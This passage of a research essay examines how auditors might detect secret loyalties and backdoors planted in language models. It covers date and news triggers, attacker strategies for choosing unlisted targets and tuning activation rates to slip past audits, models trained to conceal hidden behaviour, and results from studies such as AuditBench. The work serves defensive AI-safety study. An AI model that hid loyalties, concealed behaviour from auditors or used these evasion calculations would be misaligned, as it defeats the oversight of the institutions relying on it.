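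Drawing names at random from a larger population works poorly unless the loyalty spills over to names similar to the principal. If the principal is one of a million companies, a random sample of 1,200 has a 0.12% chance of including it. But if one company in 100 resembles the principal closely enough for the model to favour it too, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one such company. If an attacker removes the spillover, the chance of success with 1,200 names is again 0.12%.

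Ordinary bias would cause many false alarms. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models favoured left-wing politicians and Western companies, and marked down defence and pharmaceutical firms. Auditors can allow for these broad patterns by comparing each name with similar ones, but some biases are specific to one name. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 2 noticeably favoured BBB, a Dutch agrarian party. Presumably nobody planted that preference, but in a swap test it would look much like a hidden loyalty.

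Comparing several developers' models would help auditors see which preferences are unusual, but it would be less useful for detecting a model's loyalty to its own developer, one of the most likely principals. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* suggests that models commonly favour the companies that trained them. If they do, auditors who dismiss this preference as normal could also dismiss a deliberate loyalty to the developer.

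Averaging can hide a loyalty that acts rarely. Suppose it affects one of 1,000 test sentences and moves that sentence's score by ten standard deviations. That adds only 0.01 standard deviations to the favoured name's average, while random variation between sentences would typically move it by about 0.03. Auditors should also look for extreme scores in individual sentences and retest those names with new sentences.

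Swapping names also leaves the rest of the situation unchanged. If the loyalty acts only when the second reviewer is on holiday, testing all 3,000 names in a tender with both reviewers present will reveal nothing. Lamerton and Roger met a similar problem when they replaced the principal with four other politicians. The automated auditor could distinguish the principal from the others when it knew both the name and the activation condition, but not when it knew only the name.

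## Events that had not happened when the audit was done

Auditors who suspect that a loyalty depends on the second reviewer's absence can write a test in which that reviewer is away. Conditions that arise only after the audit are harder to test. Suppose the energy ministry's auditors finish in March, and in September a government to which the model is secretly loyal takes power in the exporting state. The March tests might not have included anything that would trigger the model's misbehaviour.

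How much future events limit the audit depends on what triggers the loyalty. The trigger might be a certain date, a point when the model detects that the world has changed since its training, or a particular event such as an election or a merger.

### Dates

A language model has no clock and gets the date from its instructions, the documents it reads or a web search, so auditors can give it any date they like. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an ordinary backdoor that makes a model insert vulnerable code when the prompt mentions the year 2026. Auditors could find it by running the same coding task with a different year each time. If a loyalty takes effect at some point in the next 20 years and stays in effect, a single test dated 20 years ahead would meet its condition. If it acts on only one day in the next ten years, auditors would need to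 test about 3,650 dates, with one run for each. The ministry could do that for its most important decision, but covering all 40 situations would take 146,000 runs.

An attacker may not have to put the trigger date in the training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that it was 1984, the year the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The year 1984 never appeared in the training examples, so the model must have drawn on what it already knew about the films. A developer who searched those examples for suspicious dates would have found nothing. Auditors who tried every year would still have reached 1984 if they included past years.

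Stating a year in the instructions may change only part of a model's behaviour, though. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared the year a model gives when asked with the year its verb tenses imply. To find the implied year, they gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one. Across 13 models, the implied year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

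They then told a small model that it was some other year, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its grammar matched that year in only 1.7% of cases. The best grammar result among the other models they tried was 53.3%.

Events after the audit probably matter less to auditors than they seem to. A model's weights don't change as time passes, so a model trained in 2025 will still tend to write as if it were 2025 when people use it in 2030. A loyalty triggered by a change in this implied year might never activate. Documents from later years might shift the implied year more than one sentence of instructions does, but auditors can supply such documents too.

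Delays can also work without reference to the calendar or the news. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a component added to text classifiers counts appearances of a trigger and holds back the misbehaviour until the count reaches a threshold.

### News from after the training data

A model can detect from the text it processes that time has passed since its training. For example, a briefing that names a prime minister who is absent from the model's training data is a sign that the data is out of date.

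In 2024, Price, Panickssery, Bowman and Stickland showed in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* that simple classifiers could usually separate past events from future ones using a model's internal activity. They then trained models to misbehave when shown news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Such a trigger would be useful to an attacker because developers train and test mostly on older text, so the backdoor would tend to stay inactive until people used the model.

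But Price and colleagues found that further safety training removed these backdoors effectively. That is encouraging, although their models were small and followed a fixed rule rather than pursuing anyone's interests. Lamerton and Roger cite work from the same year by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that other backdoors could persist through safety training, including one that responded to the year stated in the prompt.

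Auditors can test for a trigger of this kind without predicting anything, because they need only news that the model hasn't seen, and there is usually some by the time they start work. The difficulty is knowing when the training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff dates that developers give with the models' own answers and with estimates from tests of the models' knowledge. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave January 2025 and the model's own answer was April 2024, while the tests found changes in its knowledge around February 2023 and December 2024. DeepSeek gave no date for one of its models, and that model's own answer was ten months earlier than the tests' estimate.

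*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that training data can run a few months past the stated cutoff date, and recommends the model's release date as a safe limit. Auditors who work before the release could use the date the developer stopped training, but they might then have only a few weeks of news to work with.

Auditors would have far more material if they could make the model treat past elections and mergers as future events. For instance, they could tell it to ignore everything after January 2023 and then present the 2024 American election as news. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that this doesn't work well, because a model given such instructions still uses later information, such as Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race. A loyal model that remembered the election would also have good evidence that it was being tested.

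A model can mistake real news for a test. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without an internet connection, it denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It accepted the date once it could look up current information, but search did not always prevent this kind of mistake. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes a user asking Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model's written reasoning treated the search results as "alternate reality or satire", though its answer was correct. In reply to another question, it reasoned that someone was testing how it handled invented futures. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* also reports that the model often mistook ordinary use for an evaluation.

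A reader of the post about Gemini's reasoning joked that people could keep AI well behaved by keeping the world weird. There is some truth in this, because a loyal model that takes all recent news for a test will behave well in the audit but also hold back when the news is real, so its principal gains little. If the model instead believes all recent news, the auditors' invented news will work as well as real news. Auditors are worst off when the model can tell real news from invented news, for instance by checking several websites for the same story. They would then have to invent a consistent set of websites, which is much more work than writing a headline.

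### Attackers can't see the future either

Auditors can write tests about many particular events before they happen, though some events will surprise everybody. The ministry knows when its supply contracts expire and when the next election is due. It doesn't know whether two of its suppliers will merge, but its auditors can still write a test bid from the merged company. They can also count on the developer training a successor to the model. Kwon argues that a model seeking lasting power for its principal would have to interfere with that training.

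But the attacker, like the auditor, has to work before the event happens. Suppose that implanting a loyalty costs $10 million and that it will act once, after a merger that has a 10% chance of happening. The attack pays on average only if the act is worth more than $100 million, compared with $10 million if the merger were certain. Attackers therefore have reason to prefer events that are almost sure to happen, such as the renewal of a contract, and auditors can list many of those.

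Some attackers can cause the triggering event themselves. A gas company decides when it merges and what to call the new firm, and a government decides how to word its announcements. If the attacker has trained the model to respond to a peculiar name or phrase, that phrase works like a password, and news coverage spreads it once the attacker publishes it. Auditors have almost no chance of guessing the phrase beforehand.

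An attacker without that kind of control can leave the choice to the model, as in a judgment-based loyalty. This avoids betting on one event, but it gives auditors an advantage. Let *f* be the share of plausible futures in which the model would favour the exporting state when the ministry awards its next pipeline contract. The auditors write *n* plausible futures and test the model once in each. If their futures are a fair random sample, and the model treats them as real, the attack succeeds only if the model behaves well in all *n* and then acts in the future that really occurs. The probability of this is

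*f* × (1 − *f*)^*n*

If *f* is large, the auditors will probably catch the model. If *f* is small, they will probably miss it, but it will probably never act. The attacker does best when *f* is 1/(*n* + 1).

| Futures the auditors test | Best *f* for the attacker | Highest chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.37% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.07% |

The auditors do well here because they can test hundreds of futures and only one will happen. In practice, the futures they test won't be a representative sample. If there is a 20% chance that the real future is of a kind nobody on the audit team would think of, an attacker who could confine the loyalty to such futures would succeed up to 20% of the time. An outsider would struggle to know what the auditors had failed to imagine, though an insider who had read their plans might have a fairly good idea.

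The calculation also covers a single decision. A model that advises on hundreds of contracts has hundreds of chances to act, so a value of *f* that gives an attacker little hope of winning a particular contract may be good enough for one who doesn't mind which contract it wins.

### Repeating the audit as events occur

Auditors can avoid predicting events by testing again after the events happen. They can then use the real documents instead of inventing a realistic future.

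Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, ran a repeated audit of this kind, although they studied ordinary political behaviour rather than hidden loyalties. They wrote 573 questions in 22 forms each and asked 12 models all 12,606 versions almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Their original list of candidates named only Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They added Kamala Harris on 23 July, two days after Biden withdrew. If they had asked their questions only once, at the start of July, they would have had none about Harris, who became one of the nominees.

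Cen and colleagues also included questions whose answers the campaign should not affect, such as how American presidential elections work, and general questions on subjects including mathematics and medicine. Auditors need such controls because a model's answers can change for reasons unrelated to the news. In the study's data, answers from models with no internet access shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. A new version of GPT-4o explains the October shift. The researchers could not explain the September shifts, although the first affected several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a shift like that had come the day after an election, an auditor might have mistaken it for a loyalty that the result had activated.

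The study cost $33,482, on top of $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. To save money, Cen and colleagues cut off each answer after 128 tokens. Many of the models with web search had not reached the substance of their answers by then, so the answers looked more alike than they were. The same cutoff would have hidden a model's favouritism toward its principal if it appeared only in the last paragraph of a briefing.

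Cen and colleagues kept their questions almost entirely fixed so that they could compare answers over time, but this prevented them from following up on strange answers or surprising events. Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty would probably want both a fixed set of tests for comparison and new tests after each important event.

A repeated audit can still come too late. Suppose the ministry's auditors repeat their tests every three months, and the model advises on a gas contract 30 days after an election. The chance that an audit begins within those 30 days is only about one in three. The ministry could instead require a new audit after any major event, before the model works on decisions the event might affect. Somebody would still have to decide which events are major. An election would obviously count, but a change of ownership at a small gas trader might not, even though either could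 activate a loyalty.

### Davidson's proposed experiment

Nobody knows how well a loyalty carries over to situations its creator did not foresee, or how well tests written in advance would reveal it. In Forethought's note on data poisoning, Tom Davidson proposes an experiment that could help answer both questions. Attackers would implant a judgment-based loyalty, defenders would audit the model, and the model would then be used in situations "partially unknown to both the red team and blue team". Under the note's general rules, the attackers win only if the model gets past the audit and then misbehaves in use.

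Davidson describes the idea in two sentences, so researchers would have to work out the details. They might ask a third group to write 200 high-stakes situations, show 100 of them to both teams and keep the other 100 secret until the audit was over. Testing the withheld situations could then produce one of four results.

| | The model acts for its principal in the withheld situations | The model does not act for its principal |
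|---|---|---|
| **The audit detected the loyalty** | Tests of known situations exposed a loyalty that would have worked in new ones | The defenders caught a loyalty that would have failed anyway |
| **The audit missed the loyalty** | The attackers win | The loyalty did not carry over to new situations |

The researchers could also compare the two sets of situations. If the model acted for its principal in 70% of the situations both teams had seen but only 10% of the withheld ones, not knowing the future would be a serious handicap for attackers. To measure how much it handicaps defenders, the researchers could run the defenders' tests on the withheld situations and count how many more loyalties the audit would have caught.

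No one seems to have published a report of running the experiment. The closest is Lamerton and Roger's study, in which the loyalty usually activated even though the AI model that wrote the test conversations had written none of the training data. But they chose the activation condition themselves and made sure the test conversations met it. In Davidson's terms, the attackers knew what kind of situation the model would meet, so only the defenders had to guess.

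The experiment also needs a model that judges for itself when to act. In May 2026, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treated it as an open question whether researchers could build one with current methods. Work on this has continued. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists projects on how broad a loyalty's activation can be. *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes a hackathon organised by Apart Research and Formation Research, where participants could build loyalties with a range of activation conditions or audit ready-made ones.

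Researchers who had a model with a hidden loyalty could freeze the model and the audit, wait six months, and then test the model on events that had happened since. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* describes waiting for real events as the gold standard for judging forecasts, but a very slow one. Using an old model would avoid the wait, because several years of later news already exist, but the people attacking and defending it would already know much of that news, such as how elections turned out.

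## What auditors found when they were told part of the answer

Suppose the energy ministry's auditors correctly suspect the gas-exporting state, or know that the model misbehaves only in briefings on future supply. Researchers have run a few experiments that gave auditors this kind of head start, and others that gave them none. The head start helped less than you would expect from the case for listing targets, although some of the failures may be due to how the researchers ran the tests.

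### Five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger tested this most directly. Their three main models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, are versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each had the loyalty described earlier, and in about 70% of test conversations it encouraged a politician's extremist supporters to commit violence or sabotage. They also audited the less precise 7-billion-weight model they had trained without counter-examples.

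The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge. At level 1 they knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level 2 they also knew that models can have hidden loyalties. Level 3 added the activation condition. Level 4 gave them the principal's name instead of the condition, and level 5 gave them both.

At every level, Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques that use fixed prompts:

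- asking the model about its loyalty directly
- writing the first words of its answer, so that it had to continue them
- writing the first words of a supposedly private notebook
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

Lamerton and Roger used ten prompts for each technique and tried each prompt three times. They also ran Petri, an automated auditor, for 20 full conversations with each model at each level, and labelled the results by hand. The table combines their figures for the four models.

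| Level | What the auditor knows | Responses to fixed prompts that revealed the loyalty | Range across models and techniques | Loyal behaviour in Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 600 | 0% | None |
| 2 | Models can have hidden loyalties | 0 of 600 | 0% | None |
| 3 | The activation condition | 0 of 600 | 0% | None |
| 4 | The principal | 29 of 600 | 0–17% | Low rate |
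| 5 | Both | 62 of 600 | 0–33% | 40–70% |

Auditors who knew only the activation condition did no better than auditors who knew nothing specific. About 5% of responses revealed the loyalty when auditors knew the principal's name, and about 10% did when they knew both facts. The activation condition therefore helped only auditors who already had the name. It raised their rate from 3% to 13% for the 7-billion-weight model and from 6% to 17% for the largest, but made no difference for the smallest. Untrained versions of the models never produced a response that passed the hand check, so the 29 successes at level 4 were probably not lucky guesses.

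### Why knowing the situation did not help

The zeros at level 3 are partly a result of the method. Most of the fixed prompts ask the model about its loyalty and don't put it in the situation where the loyalty would affect its behavior. For example, an auditor could mention users with extreme views, but the model was not talking to such a user.

The standard for success was also strict, since a response counted only if it identified the right politician, activation condition and behaviour. If a model had admitted to favouring the politician but given the wrong condition, it would have counted as a miss, even though a real auditor would have found the name very useful. The zeros therefore show that no model fully confessed, but some responses may still have contained useful clues.

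At level 3, Petri could create the right situation because its instructions described a user with extreme tendencies who wants to take real action to help someone. Its task was to find out whom the model would serve, but it had only 20 conversations with each model. If it picked one of 200 prominent politicians at random each time, and the model would act in 45% of conversations about the right one, Petri would have about a 4% chance of seeing the loyalty at all. An auditor who used the activation condition to test all 200 names systematically would have a much better chance but would need thousands of runs, and Lamerton and Roger did not try this.

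At level 4, the auditors could tell the model whom it served and ask when it acted. Direct questions worked best, producing a correct account in 7–17% of responses, depending on the model. The two techniques that supplied the first words of an answer or notebook succeeded once in 240 attempts. It is surprising that direct questions worked at all, because the models had learned from examples of the behaviour, not descriptions of it. They seem to have learned something about their own activation condition from those examples.

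A real auditor would find these confessions less useful than Lamerton and Roger did. The two researchers knew the right answer, so they could discard the false confessions that their AI grader had accepted. An auditor who knew only the politician's name would have several accounts of when the model acts and would have to test each one.

### When the auditors knew everything

When given both facts, Petri brought out the loyal behaviour in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 conversations with the three main models, and in 14 of 20 with the fourth. But the untrained version of the smallest model also looked loyal in 14 of 20, probably because small models are easier to talk into harmful answers. Knowing both facts let the auditor produce the behaviour, but these results don't show what caused it.

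As matched controls, Lamerton and Roger put four other politicians' names into the fixed prompts for the 7-billion-weight model. Nine of 50 responses about the model's real principal appeared to reveal a loyalty, compared with two to four of 50 about each of the others. The difference is in the right direction, but the samples are so small that the confidence intervals overlap. The responses about the other politicians also suggest that a model's answers will sometimes indicate a loyalty it doesn't have if the question implies one.

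The most discouraging result comes from three more models that Lamerton and Roger trained on the same kind of loyalty examples, mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary conversation.

| Share of loyalty examples in the training data | Acted for the principal in the researchers' test conversations | Acted for the principal when Petri knew everything |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0 of 20 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 20 |
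| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 20 |

Two of these models would have passed an audit by someone who knew exactly whom they served and when. The auditor was testing the right situation, so coverage in the earlier formula for the chance of detection was 100%, but the chance of detection within that situation was still low. A result of zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%, so a longer audit might have caught them.

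Auditors can evidently know a correct description of the situation and still fail to write a conversation that triggers the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger think their training produced an especially narrow behaviour, which carries over poorly to conversations in a different style. They expect an attacker with better training data could fix this. The loyalty would then act more reliably in real use, but it should also be easier to trigger for an auditor who had guessed the target.

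These results may not generalise far, because they come from one loyalty in small models. The behaviour, encouraging political violence, was also unusually easy to recognise. Many auditors might overlook something subtler, such as a briefing that is slightly too favourable to a pipeline.

### Reading the training data

The method that worked best did not require auditors to predict which situations the loyalty would target. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each training dataset. They asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each was as training data. The prompt did not mention loyalties or politicians.

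| Share of loyalty examples | Expected number in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Loyalty examples among those | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

These counts are tiny. The 33% is one conversation out of three, with a standard confidence interval of 6% to 79%. But precision may not matter much. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation, and a person can read three conversations in a few minutes.

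Random sampling works better on this training data than on a model's everyday output because the loyalty took so many examples to teach. Even at the lowest share of loyalty examples, a random 100 conversations have a 96% chance of including at least one. Lamerton and Roger also trained a model to praise the politician in one fixed sentence whenever it saw a particular phrase. This backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. That fits Joe Kwon's expectation that a loyalty takes much more data than a simple trigger, although the backdoor behaviour was also much simpler. If an attacker hid 900 backdoor examples among a million ordinary conversations, a random 100 would have only about a 9% chance of including one.

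The energy ministry could not use this method without the developer, because only the developer has the training data. The method also works only if the examples look bad. A monitor that gives a 5 to a conversation about political violence might give a 1 to a competent briefing that slightly favours one gas supplier. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to craft training data that passes on a trait without showing it.

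### Auditors who were told nothing specific

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested auditors who knew that a model had a planted behaviour but not what it was. Their collection contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives four models for each behaviour.

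The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and then it submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat with the model's internal activity adjusted towards honesty | 22.3% |
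| Chat and large batches of prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and large batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat and large batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The last three tools automate techniques that Lamerton and Roger also used. Without automation, the techniques were no better than chat. Agents often ignored them, and never tried text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it. The automated versions generate up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Lamerton and Roger used ten per technique, so they might have found more with a larger and more varied set.

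But more prompts might not have been enough. On AuditBench models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Lamerton and Roger's models also learned from example conversations, so the harder half of AuditBench may be the better comparison.

### Which hidden behaviours the agents found

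The agents did best with behaviours that appear in ordinary answers. Using chat alone, they reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make users emotionally attached. Their results were much more mixed for behaviours that depend on the situation.

| Hidden behaviour | Chat only | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds help from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 with results from Petri |
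| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with results from Petri |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 with batches of prefilled answers |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | Rarely found | 14 or 15 of 16 with batches of user messages |

The figures out of 64 cover all four models with the behaviour. Each figure out of 16 covers one model with the weaker training against confession.

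The model that praises Anthropic researchers is a useful comparison for a hidden loyalty because it behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor would otherwise have to think of telling the model where the user works, but the agents got the idea from the model's output. When the tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agents then tried users from other AI companies and saw that the model treated them differently. The auditors had found a narrow activation condition that nobody had listed.

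Lamerton and Roger tried a similar technique and found nothing until they knew the principal. The results may differ because of the number and variety of prompts, how the researchers trained the models, or the behaviour itself. A model that has learned to write extremists may also need more prompting to do so than one that has learned to write researchers.

In their post introducing AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues list its hidden loyalty to Russia among the behaviours that ordinary chat often failed to bring out at all. This loyalty was also one of the six behaviours they used to develop their tools, so the tools might do worse on a loyalty that wasn't used to develop them.

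The loyalty may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a check on 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Seven models passed, but the one loyal to Russia did not. Auditors who guessed both the country and the type of task could still have found too little favouritism in that model to draw a firm conclusion.

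### Evidence without the right hypothesis

Agents sometimes misread good evidence. One AuditBench model becomes far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery. Another model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one.

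This is probably the best support for threat models in these experiments, because a list of likely targets gives auditors hypotheses to test. An agent that already suspected favouritism towards Russia would know what to look for in a briefing on sanctions.

But a list can also mislead auditors. The Petri results came from 106 stock scenarios, most of them about opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of their audits, they tested ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which the other agents almost never raised. The ministry's auditors could make the same mistake if they spent their time on the suspects at the top of their list and ignored odd behaviour that pointed elsewhere.

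Auditors with no list can often find the general topic. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) worked with the AuditBench models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They gave an AI auditor answers a model had given to questions about itself. The auditor named at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 38% of the time with three answers and 80% of the time with 20.

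They also trained copies of the original Llama model on the hidden models' everyday answers. These copies learned about the behaviour more readily than they learned to conceal it, and three answers from a copy were enough 78% of the time. However, the auditor's descriptions of the copies were often incomplete. It typically reported that a model promoted animal welfare but missed that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals. Even with 50 answers, the auditor exactly described a copy's behaviour only 49% of the time.

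False alarms were common. One prompt told the models not to deny having goals. When the auditor received 50 answers to this prompt from an unmodified Llama, it correctly found no hidden behaviour only 8% of the time. It usually reported an invented goal, such as keeping users engaged. An auditor who expected a hidden loyalty might believe in one just as readily.

### Knowing what disloyalty looks like

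Auditors might also know what a disloyal act looks like without knowing what triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* proposes that the auditor briefly train the model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of the trainable weights change, typically 3–25%. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more easily than a model without it.

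The researchers first tried the new method on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions said nobody would review their answers. Ten other attacks, including prefilled answers, could not distinguish these models from clean ones. The new method distinguished all five, and the auditor did not have to mention the lack of review. It also worked on the seven AuditBench models that had passed the check, using examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviour.

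They did not try the method on a hidden loyalty, because the model loyal to Russia had failed the check. They also have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. Using it requires permission to train the model, so the ministry's auditors could not use it in an ordinary black-box audit.

If the method does work on loyalties, it would mainly save auditors from having to guess the situations. They would still have to guess the beneficiary, because an obvious example of favouritism has to favour someone. For the ministry, that could mean preparing 25 sets of training examples, one for each principal, instead of running tests in 1,000 cells. Each set would need controls, but this could still be much less work.

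### Access to the model

Human auditors have found a hidden objective without any hints about it. In a 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers earned rewards, and to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective. Access to the model's internals seems to have helped. Lamerton and Roger report that methods that read its internal activity could recover the objective, whereas asking it directly never did under realistic conditions.

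A second experiment from 2025 also suggests that the auditors' level of access matters. Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, and black-box access was not enough.

The AuditBench results are less clear. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools that read or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat. The best black-box tools beat them even on the easier models. Lamerton and Roger encourage others to try tools that use internal activity on their loyal models, which would show whether access to the internals can make up for not knowing the principal.

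At the July 2026 hackathon on hidden loyalties, one participant spent the weekend auditing a ready-made model with 7 billion weights. The model denied any hidden loyalty when asked directly, but in invented business scenarios it played down security flaws and advised against disclosing them. When the participant gave it the same case with different company names, it was stricter with the control company than with the target. This fits Lamerton and Roger's finding that a suspected name and a matched control are useful together. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one weekend's work on one model, and models without a planted loyalty also favour some companies.

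### Nobody measured coverage

None of these experiments had auditors list likely targets before they learned the real one. Lamerton and Roger gave the auditors correct facts. The AuditBench agents made their ten guesses after investigating the model, and Prasanna and colleagues' auditor wrote its description after reading the answers. The results help estimate how often auditors detect a hidden behaviour when they know where to look or when they have no idea, but not how often they would know where to look.

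Petri's 106 scenarios come closest to a list written in advance, because Sheshadri and colleagues used the default set without adapting it to their 14 behaviours. Agents with the Petri results succeeded 30.9% of the time, slightly less often than agents without them. That rate doesn't measure how many of the behaviours the scenarios covered, because the agents could also chat with the model. The scenarios were also never meant to cover every kind of hidden behaviour.

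AuditBench is also too small to give a precise estimate. If auditors wrote a list beforehand and it included nine of the 14 behaviours, a standard confidence interval for their coverage would be about 39% to 84%. To estimate a coverage of 60% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 90 independently chosen targets. For hidden loyalties, those targets would have to include some obscure principals. Auditors would list Russia and a well-known politician among their first guesses, so coverage measured on loyalties like these would probably be too high.

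## Auditing without a complete list

Nobody has measured how many hidden loyalties an auditor's list would cover, so auditors have good reason to plan for the ones it would miss. Safety engineers had a similar argument in the 1970s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the risks of nuclear power by listing the ways an accident could happen. Critics objected that no finite list could include the infinite number of possible accidents. They would never trust the result, however careful the work, because they worried about the accidents nobody had thought of.

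Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, accepted that the list of reactor risks was incomplete, but not that this was a reason to stop building reactors. Every alternative also has risks that nobody has thought of, so an incomplete list is no reason to choose one over another. The same applies to the energy ministry, since someone could bribe its human analysts in ways that no list includes.

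Kaplan and Garrick added a category called "other" to the list and asked how probable it was. The main evidence is that no accident in this category has happened yet, since engineers would have listed any that had. They applied Bayes' theorem to this evidence as they would for a listed accident. For example, after 1,000 reactor-years without an unlisted accident, someone who began with no opinion about the rate could be 95% confident that it was below 0.3% per reactor-year.

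### The probability of "other" when someone picks the target

The same reasoning is much less reassuring for auditors of AI models, because a hidden loyalty may affect a model's behavior for years without anybody noticing, while a reactor accident is hard to miss. Suppose developers have released 100 models and nobody has found an unlisted loyalty in any of them. If people would have noticed every such loyalty, auditors could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of models have one. If people would have noticed only one in ten, the limit rises to about 30%.

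An attacker's choice of target might depend on what auditors put on their list, whereas reactor accidents don't depend on what engineers put on theirs. The ministry's audit had a 72% chance of catching a loyalty that was on its list and appeared in 3% of runs. Suppose its catch-all tests catch only 5% of unlisted loyalties. An attacker then gets past the audit 28% of the time with a listed target and 95% of the time with an unlisted one. If we ignore the penalty for getting caught, an attacker who knows these odds should choose the unlisted target unless the listed one is worth at least 3.4 times as much.

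If auditors improve their tests of the listed situations until they catch 95% of the loyalties there, a listed target has to be worth 19 times as much as an unlisted one for an attacker to prefer it. Better tests of listed situations therefore push attackers towards unlisted ones, which lowers the audit's coverage. Better catch-all tests have the opposite effect. With the original tests of listed situations, catching half of the unlisted loyalties would reduce the ratio from 3.4 to 1.8.

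So "other" has no fixed probability that auditors could look up or calculate from past cases, but they can still report a range. With these detection rates, the audit would catch 59% of loyalties if coverage were 80%, and 32% if it were 40%.

Financial auditors deal with dishonest managers without estimating this probability. IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), an international standard on fraud, notes that managers can override a company's controls in unpredictable ways. Auditors must therefore treat this as a fraud risk in every audit, however much they trust the managers, and must always carry out certain checks, including testing journal entries and looking for bias in accounting estimates. Similarly, auditors of an AI model could always test for loyalty to its developer, even if they see no reason to suspect it.

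### Tests that nobody expects

ISA 240 also requires auditors to make some of their choices unpredictable, including which procedures they use and when. Under PCAOB's *AS 2301*, for example, auditors can examine accounts that they would normally skip as too small or too safe, vary the timing of their work, visit different locations each year, or arrive unannounced.

The ministry's auditors could spend some of their 1,000 catch-all runs on replies to letters from the public, a task that hardly any threat model would include. They could also test the live service through an ordinary employee's account on a day chosen at random. If they asked the developer for a copy of the model, a dishonest insider could give them one without the hidden loyalty.

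Like any random sample, the 1,000 runs would usually miss rare behaviour. They have only a 39% chance of revealing a loyalty that appears in 0.05% of such runs.

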